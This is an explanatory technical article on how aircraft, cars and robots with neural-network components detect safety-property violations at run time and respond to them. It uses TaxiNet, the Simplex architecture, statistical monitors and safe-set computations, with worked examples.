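# Responding to safety property violations at run time in aircraft, road vehicles and other learning systems

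## What a property violation is and what can follow it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Aircraft and cars are safety-critical systems, and some now contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Often it is a neural network that interprets camera images or issues control commands. Such a system can violate one of its safety requirements while it is running, with people aboard or nearby. Run-time response is the branch of safety engineering that covers how the system detects the violation, what it does instead of carrying on, and whether that is safer.

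TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway, illustrates the parts of the problem. Boeing developed it for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and several research groups have since used it as a test case. A camera on the right wing faces forward. In the version that *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes, a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from each image. The cross-track error is the sideways distance in metres between the aircraft and the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's nose and that line. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer the aircraft.

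An error in the position estimate can take the aircraft off the centreline even when no hardware has failed and no program has crashed. If the aircraft's own shadow falls across the camera image on a clear afternoon, the network might place the aircraft two metres to the left of its true position. The controller, working as designed, would then steer right, away from the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, found in a flight simulator that shadows, dim morning light and a crossing runway that hid the markings all misled the network. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, the failures they had found disappeared.

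To say that something has gone wrong here, an engineer needs a property, which is a precise statement that must hold of the system or of a part of it. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□(CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is cross-track error, and the box means "at every moment". A violation is any run of the system that makes the statement false. Other researchers chose a looser statement for the same task. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) has two properties: the first is only that the aircraft will not leave the runway, and the second is that the controller will guide it towards the middle.

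The choice of property affects which response is appropriate. An aircraft two metres off the centreline has violated Boeing's property but is still on the pavement. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating keeping the two errors within bounds as the functional objective and not running off the side of the runway as the safety objective. A gentle correction may be enough when the functional objective is violated, while a threat to the safety objective may require braking.

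There is little time to decide. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off the line moves sideways at about 0.44 metres per second, so it goes from the centreline to the 1.5-metre limit in roughly three and a half seconds. At 25 knots, still a modest taxiing speed, it takes about 1.3 seconds.

### Why checking beforehand is not enough

A reader may object that Boeing should have found the shadow problem before the system was used near a runway. For ordinary flight software, aviation has a demanding standard, DO-178C, which asks developers to show that a program does what its requirements say and nothing else. Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. They have to explain any code that no test reached, because it may do something nobody asked for.

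In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2020) explained that the method fails for a neural network because nothing in the source code traces back to a requirement. The same multiplications and additions run on every image, so a few tests can exercise all of the code. A very large set of fitted numbers determines the output, and a reviewer cannot tell which requirement any one of them serves.

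Testing the behaviour directly helps, up to a point. Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, many from awkward starting positions, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent of them. Retraining on more varied images brought the best of their general-purpose versions down to 0.6 per cent, or about one run in 170. Four thousand such runs add up to about 33 hours of taxiing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation reserves the phrase "extremely improbable" for failures on the order of one in a billion flight hours. No plausible amount of this kind of simulation would add up to a billion hours.

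Stronger methods of proof would narrow the gap, but every proof rests on assumptions about the world that can stop being true. TaxiNet was trained on a finite set of images, as *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, while light, weather and camera faults vary without end. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that checks on a robot's training and plans cannot account in advance for an object that slips, a person who walks in or a sensor that fails during the job.

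### Monitoring, verification and assurance

So the system needs something to monitor it while it runs. Brat and Pai (2023) found that the literature used three terms for this interchangeably, and they distinguished the terms in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations.

Run-time monitoring means observing a system, its functions or its surroundings while the system runs. On the taxiing aircraft, a monitor could estimate the cross-track error from satellite navigation and compare it with the limit. Run-time verification is monitoring by a verification procedure that runs during operation, such as a program that evaluates a formula like the one above against incoming data. Brat and Pai treat these two terms as synonyms for most purposes. Run-time assurance is broader and consists of the monitor together with the functions it triggers, such as a recovery, a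 switch to a backup, an alarm or a shutdown. The fallback is whatever the system does instead of following the learned component.

The industry standard for aircraft, ASTM F3269, promotes run-time assurance as a way to use functions that never went through the usual development checks. Brat and Pai disagree. They want the learned component to meet its full assurance obligations anyway, because safety is a property of the combined system and a better component adds a layer of defence. Their position seems sounder, if only because a poor component would trigger the fallback constantly, and the fallback can fail too.

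Even with a good monitor, someone must still decide what the fallback should be. Suppose the satellite-based monitor detects that the aircraft is three metres off the line and moving outwards. Hard braking will probably keep it on the pavement, but will also leave it standing on a runway that another aircraft may need. Cofer lists both keeping the aircraft on the runway and minimising unnecessary stops there as safety requirements for the taxiing system. The alarm contains no information about which requirement should take priority.

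For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says designers should specify the signal and threshold for each monitored condition, the response it requires, the deadline for that response, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. Even an accurate alarm is worthless if it arrives too late for safe intervention. According to *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a monitor should distinguish between an assumption that holds, one that has failed, and one whose status is unknown because the evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous. The unknown case needs its own justified response, and the paper rejects the idea that stopping or asking a person for approval is always safe.

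Stopping a system can keep it safer without helping it finish its task. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), researchers injected faults into a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, for example by rotating the direction of its commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe region. When the arm stopped at the monitor's alarm, the number fell to 19. The arm finished the task in 6.67 per cent of faulty runs without the stop and 5.56 per cent with it. Stopping made little difference to completion because the faulty arm usually failed anyway. Leaving the task unfinished is acceptable when an arm is putting a wine bottle on a rack, but it would not be for an aircraft in flight.

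### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers had names for this difference long before neural networks. A design is fail-safe if a fault leads to a harmless state. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to electromechanical railway signals of the late nineteenth century. Designers made these signals show "stop" when unpowered, so that a broken wire or a failed relay would put them in the safe state. A modern hospital infusion pump can likewise respond to a fault by stopping and calling a nurse.

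A design is fail-operational if the function continues despite the fault. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because switching them off at 10,000 metres would be dangerous. Other designs continue with reduced speed or capability, which some engineers call fail-degraded.

Both labels apply to a function in a particular setting. A taxiing aircraft can often fail safe by braking, but once airborne it needs something to keep flying it.

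Learned components also undermine an assumption behind the railway signal, that a failure will cut off the input. When the wire breaks, the current stops and the signal falls to "stop". A network that has lost the centreline still produces two numbers for every image, in the same format as before, and the controller cannot detect that they are wrong. A fail-safe design with a learned component therefore depends on a monitor to detect wrong outputs and treat them as missing. A monitor that relies on the same camera in the same bad light may fail at the same moment, so Brat and Pai ask that neither the monitor nor the backup be vulnerable to the conditions that disable the component they guard.

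### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to keep a function going is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over if a complex one is about to make the system unsafe. It came from work on a different problem, which was how to introduce new control software while the controlled system is running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrates the method on a process from semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, who co-wrote the paper, generalised the idea in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

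Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrated Simplex with sorting. A slow program that engineers have proved correct backs up a fast, unverified one. A quick check shows whether the fast program's output is in order, and if the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the work. Control is harder to check, because often nobody can tell from a steering command alone whether it is correct. Simplex instead makes an easier check, which is whether the system would still be in a condition that the simple controller can handle after the command. If so, the command goes through. Sha's example of an aircraft in service is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller is backed up by a second one that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of flight that the older laws can manage.

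In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the aircraft standard of that name, first published in 2017, to these two works. Neural networks, among other things, now fill the role of the 1998 complex controller. Cofer asked whether anyone can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network itself. This seems possible for taxiing, since satellite navigation and brakes provide much of what is needed. It is much less clear for a car that has to interpret a crowded street.

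### The possible responses

Switching to a backup controller is only one of the things a system can do after a violation, or when one is about to happen. The main options are these:

- Alter the command: the learned component stays in charge, and a filter changes an unsafe command as little as it can.
- Switch controller: a simpler, better-assured backup controller takes over.
- Reduce speed or function: the system carries on more slowly, or without its riskier capabilities.
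- Stop: the system comes to rest and stays there.
- Hand over to a person: a pilot, driver or remote operator takes control.
- End the mission: the system gives up its task and goes to a place where it can safely finish, as when an aircraft lands early.

Designers combine these responses. The taxiing system that Cofer presented has three commands, for normal running, slowing and halting. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover its estimate, which avoids some needless halts. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a monitor that first checks whether a second network can do the job under current conditions, and turns to an assured fallback only if neither network can. For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds limited retries and a return to an earlier safe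 condition, and bases the choice of response on the type of failure, the level of risk, the surroundings and who holds authority.

A system may still have work to do after it stops. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that is holding a mug and whose next movement would enter a restricted area. Blocking the movement is easy, but the robot is still holding the mug. To put the mug down, the robot needs a suitable surface and a clear path to it. Before the robot resumes, something has to check that the area is free and the load is stable.

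Every option on the list is a bad choice in some situations. A car that brakes to a halt can end up in a live lane with traffic coming up behind. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle in a safe place, as Hobbs and colleagues describe. A handover works only if a person is alert and has enough time to understand the situation. Altering a command requires trustworthy knowledge of where the system is, and the drifting estimate may have been the only source of that knowledge. No single response suits every system, because the choice depends on where the system can safely remain in its setting and whether enough of it still works to get there in time.

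## Working out what has failed

A property can fail in service even though engineers proved, correctly, that it holds. The explanation lies in the form of the proof. Nobody proves outright that an aircraft will stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Engineers prove that it will do so if certain assumptions hold, for instance that the position estimate is never more than half a metre out, that the tyres grip, and that the computer runs the program as written:

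A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⇒ φ

Each A is an assumption, φ is the property, and ∧ means "and". If the runway ices over and the tyres lose their grip, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to this aircraft.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, treat an assumption as a restriction on the system's starting state, how it moves in response to commands, or how its sensors turn the true state into readings. Developers cannot settle all of these in advance. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that assumptions about a component's surroundings stay open until somebody decides what those surroundings will be. They propose verifying the component beforehand and monitoring the assumptions after deployment.

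### A worked example

Suppose that a network small enough to check by hand steers the taxiing aircraft. Its input x is the estimated distance, in metres, of the aircraft to the right of the centreline. Its output y is a steering command in degrees to the left:

y = 4·max(0, x) − 6·max(0, x − 1)

The engineer wants to prove that whenever x is between 0.5 and 2, the command is at least 2 degrees to the left. The graph of y consists of straight segments that meet at x = 0 and x = 1, so its lowest value in that range must be at 0.5, 1 or 2. At those points y is 2, 4 and 2, which proves the property.

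The aircraft can still leave the line. If it drifts to x = 4, outside the range of the proof, the command is −2, which steers it further out. If the surface is icy, the aircraft slides straight on even though the network commands 2 degrees left. A bad measurement, which a shadow can cause, is worse. If x = 1 when the aircraft is actually one metre to the left of the line, the network commands 4 degrees left, as the engineer proved it would, and steers the aircraft further out. A memory fault could also change the 6 in the formula to an 8, which would make the command at x = 2 zero.

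Only the memory fault violates the property that the engineer proved for the network. In the other cases, the network still satisfies that property, but the aircraft violates its own. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the same point about TaxiNet, whose outputs always lie in the safe range even though the whole system can reach an error state.

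### Statistical guarantees

Sometimes engineers can show only that a property holds with high probability, so a violation may occur even if every assumption holds. One such guarantee uses a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the permitted region, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. A system that starts with a score of 0.05 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever leaving the region.

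Accuracy measured in tests is an even weaker guarantee, because it carries over only to data that resemble the test data. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues cite networks that detect polyps in medical images. The networks' detection rates fell significantly when the lighting or the medical centre changed.

A certificate learned from data may be wrong from the start or become wrong when the surroundings change, so the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* tests it during operation. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is a weight set from earlier changes. If B does not rise on average, as the certificate claims, the total has no tendency to grow, and an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance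 of going off during a run. Seventeen factors of 1.2 in a row would trigger the alarm, but a factor of 1.2 followed by one of 0.8 lowers the total slightly.

This alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system. It does not predict a violation. A system can move towards the edge of the permitted region without triggering the alarm if the movement is consistent with the certificate.

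### Assumption failures and property failures

A safety property can still hold when an assumption behind it fails. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the cart and pole moved in ways that were very unlikely under the training conditions, but the network kept the pole up. A monitor for unfamiliar conditions would have stopped the cart unnecessarily. In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) warn that over-cautious alarms do harm, citing hospital monitors that sound so often that they fatigue staff and put patients at risk. They prefer to monitor the safety property directly.

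That seems right where somebody can measure or forecast the property early enough. Otherwise, the assumptions are the only early evidence. Ruchkin and colleagues build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, then combine the estimates. If two independent assumptions have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, multiplying them gives about 0.86 confidence that the proof still applies. In their tests on a mountain car (a standard control exercise) and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimate matched the true frequencies better than the separate monitors did, and it predicted safety violations.

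The method works only if broken assumptions tend to coincide with broken properties. If the engineers had proved safety only for a noiseless sensor, every real sensor would break the assumption and the alarm would sound constantly. Conversely, if the property fails while every assumption appears to hold, either a monitor is wrong or the proof depended on an unstated assumption.

### Where a monitor can take its readings

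Cofer lists four places to monitor a system with a learned component: the component's inputs, internal activity and outputs, and the state of the whole system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for monitoring the first three, mostly in networks that interpret images.

An input monitor compares each new image with the training images. One common design uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. Simpler image statistics are good at catching camera defects and changes in light or weather, but they miss subtler novelties, such as a dog crossing the road when the network has no category for dogs. An alarm warns that conditions have changed, but the network's answer may still be right. The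 network can also be wrong without an alarm, since networks make mistakes on ordinary images too, so Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch rather than the unfamiliar images.

Engineers can monitor a network's internal activity by recording which artificial neurons become active on the training data and flagging any pattern outside that record. This may catch an image that looks normal but that the network processes oddly. The alarm does not show the size or direction of the error, so a controller cannot use it to correct the steering. There is also no settled advice on which layer of the network to monitor, and the best choice varies between datasets.

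Output monitors check a network's output before it reaches the controller. If TaxiNet's estimate of the aircraft's position jumps by three metres between two frames, at least one estimate must be wrong, because no aircraft moves sideways that fast. A steady error passes this check, for example when a shadow shifts every estimate by two metres. The network's own confidence score is a poor safeguard because it can be high even when the output is wrong. It is better to compare the output with another sensor, and researchers have used laser range-finders and second cameras for this. The comparison works for distances and shapes, but much less well for the meaning of road signs, and a disagreement between two sensors does not by itself show which one is at fault.

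Only an alarm based on the state of the whole system, such as a satellite-based position check, concerns the safety property itself. It is also the last alarm to be raised. Once the aircraft has crossed the limit, the response can only reduce the consequences. The reading is the same whether the cause was a shadow, ice or a jammed nose wheel, so the designer knows that action is needed but not which action will work.

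These weaknesses are a good reason to combine monitors, as Cofer's taxiing design does. The evidence for individual detection methods is weaker than one would expect from the number of papers. Ferreira and colleagues report that an earlier comparison found several methods unsatisfactory despite good results in the original publications.

### Forecasting a violation

A monitor can reduce this delay by predicting where the system will be over the next few seconds and checking the property against that prediction. This requires a measure of how well the property holds, called the robustness value, which is negative when the property is violated. For the rule that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres of the line, the robustness is 1.5 minus the largest offset over the period. If the predicted offsets are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, the robustness is 0.3.

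The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor needs an allowance for error. Conformal prediction calculates one from the errors in past forecasts. Suppose that in 90 per cent of earlier cases the forecast overstated the margin by no more than 0.4 metres. The monitor subtracts 0.4 from the predicted margin of 0.3, gets −0.1, and raises an alarm. If new cases come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones, the true margin will be at least as large as the reduced figure 90 per cent of the time. This does not mean that 90 per cent of alarms will be correct or that the monitor will catch 90 per cent of violations.

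But a monitor is most needed when conditions have changed, and the old record is then unreliable. Lin and colleagues use an adaptive version, which adjusts the allowance as it runs. It starts with a permitted error rate of 0.1. Each time a bound fails, the monitor lowers the permitted rate by 0.0045, which makes the next bounds more conservative. Each time a bound holds, it raises the rate by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore offset one failure, so over a long period about one bound in ten fails, however conditions change.

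They tested the method on two simulated cars with learned controllers. A small F1Tenth model racing car drove round a square of corridors 1.5 metres wide, steering by 21 laser range readings, and the researchers degraded the readings, for example by removing five of them. A second car, whose controller had trained with one other vehicle on a two-lane track, faced up to five. The monitor had to warn of a coming breach of a minimum distance, at most five time steps ahead. The researchers also retrained the forecaster on situations that it had predicted badly. These are their averages over ten trials in the hardest version of each test:

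| Test and method | Share of violations caught | Share of alarms that were correct | Steps of warning (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five readings missing: forecast alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| Five readings missing: adaptive allowance | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| Five readings missing: adaptive allowance and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Five other vehicles: forecast alone | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.16 |
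| Five other vehicles: adaptive allowance | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| Five other vehicles: adaptive allowance and retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

With missing readings, nearly all of the improvement came from retraining, which requires data from that same fault. A car encountering the fault for the first time is closer to the case in the second row, where the monitor detected little more than half of the violations. On the crowded track, the monitor detected almost all of the violations, but about four in ten alarms were false.

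The guarantee also allows more than one bound in ten to fail. With the settings used here, the proof limits the share of failed bounds over T steps to 0.1 + 21/T. That is about 20 per cent for 200 steps, the small car's longest run, and more than half for 50 steps. The failures could cluster at a sharp corner. The monitor also had an exact map and the exact positions of the car and obstacles, so the experiment did not test the kind of failure that caused TaxiNet's errors.

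*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that must infer distances and speeds from images, though it judges only the present and the recent past. On Waymo driving data redrawn as small overhead pictures, its bounds held at least 90 per cent of the time, as intended, but they often left it uncertain whether a property held. One of the harder properties held at 62 per cent of time steps. The better of the two designs could certify it at 32.6 per cent of time steps when the guarantee covered one randomly chosen moment, and at only 4.3 per cent when it had to cover a whole run. It could certify simple clearance in front of the car much more often, at 96.9 and 64.1 per cent of time steps respectively.

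Other researchers forecast the effect of a specific action. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a detector on successful and failed robot runs, then predict how risky the detector will rate the situation after the robot's next proposed action. The robot can then drop a risky action before starting it.

### What the response depends on

After an alarm, the system has to determine which of its information is still reliable. Cofer's taxiing design has three separate position estimates. It uses satellite navigation by default, conventional image processing if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and inertial sensors, which add up measured accelerations, if both are unavailable. The inertial estimate deteriorates quickly, so a fallback that relies on it has to finish within seconds. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position out by about 0.6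 metres after 5 seconds and 2.5 metres after 10, which is more than the limit the monitor is supposed to enforce.

The same question applies to the actuators, the parts that carry out commands. If the aircraft fails to turn because its nose wheel has jammed, a better steering controller won't help, but the brakes may work. If the cause is ice, the brakes may not work either.

The time remaining depends on the margin and on how fast it is shrinking. An aircraft 1.1 metres off the line and moving outwards at 0.44 metres per second reaches the 1.5-metre limit in 0.9 seconds. Detection, switching and the manoeuvre all have to fit into that time, so Brat and Pai ask for monitors that detect an impending violation early enough for the safety controller to prevent it. Because the runway edge is further away, a response that is too late for the 1.5-metre limit may still keep the aircraft on the runway.

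The right response also depends on whether the cause is momentary or lasting. Slowing down may be enough when the cause is a shadow that passes in a second or two. If a sensor has died, continuing at low speed only postpones the problem unless there is a spare. Ferreira and colleagues add that the remedy depends on the type of cause. Software can sometimes clean up an image degraded by fog, and a backup sensor can replace a broken one, but neither helps with an object that the network never learned to recognise. In that case, the system should not rely on getting a better estimate later.

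## Finding a state in which the system can safely remain

A car can brake to a halt and stay there, but an aeroplane in flight has to keep moving, and a spacecraft has no brakes and no surface to stop on. Control theory describes these differences in terms of states. A state is the list of numbers an engineer needs to predict how a machine will move next, such as its position, heading and speed.

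### Staying within the limits now and later

The constraint set contains all the states that do not break the property at this moment. Engineers usually write the property as a function h that is zero or positive when the property holds:

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

Here x is the state. For the taxiing aircraft, h is the margin left before the 1.5-metre limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. If they are 31 metres apart and closing fast, they are still in the constraint set, even though the pilots may no longer be able to turn away in time.

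So a useful definition of safety has to cover the future. A safe set is a part of the constraint set from which a controller can keep the system within the constraint set for all future time. What makes this possible is forward invariance, which means that a system that is once inside the set is always inside it:

x(0) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0

Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the machine. A car has a larger safe set with a controller that brakes hard than with one that brakes gently. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the brakes, steering and engine that the machine actually has:

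K = {x(0) : some available control keeps x(t) in C for every t ≥ 0}

A state in C but outside K breaks no property yet, but no controller can prevent a violation later.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall and cannot steer round it. The car is *d* metres from the wall, its speed is *v* metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most *a* metres per second squared. The property is that the car does not hit the wall, so the constraint set is every state in which *d* is zero or more.

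Under full braking, the car stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2a metres. It can stop in time only if this is no more than d, which gives:

v² ≤ 2ad

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a braking limit of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 900/12 = 75 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from the wall, a collision is unavoidable, and even with full braking the car hits the wall 2.1 seconds later at about 62 km/h. But it has not yet broken any property, and a monitor that measures only the gap will show 50 metres of clearance. The car can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at 24.5 metres per second or less.

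The inequality gives the exact boundary of the viability kernel. Let the spare margin be m = 2ad − v². Under full braking, d falls at a rate of v and v falls at a rate of a, so m changes at a rate of −2av + 2av = 0. A car that starts with m at zero or above can therefore keep it there by braking fully. Gentler braking makes m fall, and no action raises it while the car is moving towards the wall. A car with negative m must therefore still be moving when d reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the same boundary for a braking limit of 1.

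*A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that stopping distance depends on brake pressure, the tyres and the road surface. If ice reduces the car's braking limit to 1.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 300 metres to stop from the same speed. The constraint set is the same, but a car 200 metres from the wall is now outside the viability kernel. Any delay before the brakes act adds to the stopping distance.

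### Computing the safe set in advance

The wall problem has two state variables and a one-line answer. For more complicated machines, the standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the states that break the property. In the version that Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) describe in *The Safety Filter*, a computer gives each state a value V and updates it repeatedly:

V(x) ← min{ h(x), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(x′) }

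Here x′ is the state one time step later. The computer starts with V equal to h everywhere and repeats the update until the values stop changing. V(x) is then the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller makes the best choices and disturbances, such as wind, are as bad as the model allows. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is zero or more. For the car 50 metres from the wall, h is 50 but V is −25, because the car needs 75 metres to stop even under full braking.

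Once V has been computed, a run-time monitor only has to look up its value for the current state. The difficulty is computing V at every grid point. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables require 10,000 points, while an aircraft model with eight variables requires 10 million billion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables.

A grid-based method can also label an unsafe state as safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes that the usual numerical methods for viability kernels guarantee a correct result only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid. It offers a method that errs on the side of caution at every grid resolution.

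Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, and recent methods handle many more variables. *Contract2Reach* (2026) changes the training problem so that the network has a single well-defined target. In three benchmarks, it located the boundary of the set more accurately than earlier neural methods but labelled unsafe states as safe at a similar rate. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network towards a deliberately cautious answer, but proves its guarantee for the exact solution, which training only approximates. A designer who uses one of these networks to safeguard another neural network therefore still has to verify the safeguard.

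### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

Finding a small safe set is usually easy. Engineers can often name one, such as "standing still, clear of obstacles", from their knowledge of the machine. They call it the backup set, B, and pair it with a backup manoeuvre that brings the system into B and keeps it there. For the car facing the wall, the manoeuvre is full braking.

To test any other state, the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state. The state passes if the simulated system stays in the constraint set all the way and ends in the backup set:

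S = {x : x_b(t) ∈ C for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and x_b(T) ∈ B}

Here x_b(t) is the state after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre, and T is the length of the simulation. Simulating a few seconds is enough to show safety for all future time, because the system can stay in B indefinitely once it reaches it.

Suppose the car's computer runs this test ten times a second while the learned component holds the speed at 30 metres per second. When the wall is 80 metres away, one more step will bring the car to 77 metres. Braking from there takes 75 metres, so the test passes and the car carries on. At 77 metres, another step would bring it to 74, and the simulated car hits the wall, so the computer rejects that step and brakes immediately. The car stops 2 metres short of the wall, as it did in the previous test's simulation. The same reasoning applies at every step, so a car that starts in S never leaves it, as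 long as the model is accurate.

Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit check, because nobody has to write down the boundary of the safe set. An explicit check, which looks up the state in a set computed beforehand, takes little computing at run time, but the set goes out of date when the road ices over or a new obstacle appears. An implicit check can include the new friction or obstacle in the next simulation, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Designers can combine the two by computing a larger backup set in advance, so that the simulated manoeuvre reaches it sooner.

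A simulation can also miss a violation between its time steps. At 30 metres per second, a car moves 3 metres in a tenth of a second, which is enough for the simulation to skip over a pedestrian. Smaller time steps and wider clearances around obstacles both reduce the problem.

If the current state or the braking force is uncertain, the test must be stricter. The computer has to consider every future path that the uncertainty allows, which engineers call the forward-reachable set. If the distance to the wall could be wrong by 2 metres and the brakes might deliver only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop and another 2 for the measurement error. It therefore fails this test at 80 metres, where it passed the simple one. The allowance must also cover the errors that the learned component makes. If a shadow shifts the position estimate by 5 metres, a 2-metre allowance is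 too small.

A safe state can fail an implicit check. A car that cannot stop in time but could steer into an empty lane will fail if the only backup manoeuvre is braking. As Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a poor backup manoeuvre shrinks the set of states that pass.

Testing whether a system can retreat safely may keep it from reaching its goal if the test covers too short a period. In one simulation, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. Model predictive shielding tested only whether the robot could carry on for a tenth of a second and then retreat. It kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and the robot never reached its goal. With another method, gatekeeper, which tested whether the robot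 could carry on for up to ten seconds before retreating, the robot waited for the obstacle to pass once and then reached the goal. Over five trials, the normal controller stayed in charge for 87.5 per cent of the time with gatekeeper and 55.3 per cent with model predictive shielding.

For machines with more than about six state variables, the implicit check looks like the better choice. It usually errs by intervening unnecessarily, whereas a badly computed explicit set can let the machine enter a state from which it cannot recover. This advantage depends on the model's accuracy. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, an implicit check will also allow a step that leads to such a state.

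### Rest

For a ground vehicle, the natural backup set is standing still in a clear place, and the same works for an aircraft that can hover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports quadrotor tests in which the backup set was every state inside a virtual fence with a speed close to zero. The quadrotor model had 13 state variables, far too many for a grid-based computation. With the implicit check, the quadrotor stopped before reaching the fence, even when flying at more than 100 km/h.

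The backup set there allowed a small speed because even the slightest gust would take the aircraft out of a set containing only states with zero speed. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a wider region around the resting states, or a controller that returns the system to them after a disturbance.

A machine that never leaves its backup set is safe but useless. Hsu and colleagues point out that customers might return a robot that stays safe by never moving. They also describe early self-driving prototypes that took the motorway exit because they could not find a safe gap to merge into. The simulation test avoids such excessive caution by letting the machine go anywhere from which it can still get back to the backup set.

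### Loiter circles

In the air, a fixed-wing aircraft can use a circle at constant height as its backup set. The size of the circle follows from the forces on the aircraft. When the aircraft banks at an angle φ, its lift L tilts by the same angle. The vertical part of the lift has to support the weight, and the horizontal part has to supply the force that bends the path into a circle of radius r:

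L cos φ = mg

L sin φ = mv²/r

Here m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the airspeed. Dividing the second equation by the first gives:

r = v²/(g tan φ)

An aircraft circling at 60 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank has a turn radius of 3,600/(9.81 × 0.577), or about 636 metres. The circle is nearly 1.3 kilometres across, and each lap takes about 67 seconds. Doubling the speed quadruples the radius. A steeper bank tightens the circle but requires more lift from the wings. At 45 degrees the radius falls to 367 metres, while the lift rises from 1.15 to 1.41 times the weight.

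An aircraft can safely remain in a turn only if the whole circle is in clear airspace. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) defines a backup set for an aircraft that must not cross a straight boundary. The aircraft must be in a steady, level turn, and the centre of its circle must be at least one radius plus a margin from the boundary. In the paper's model, the centre stays fixed during the turn, so if the condition holds once, it holds for the rest of the turn.

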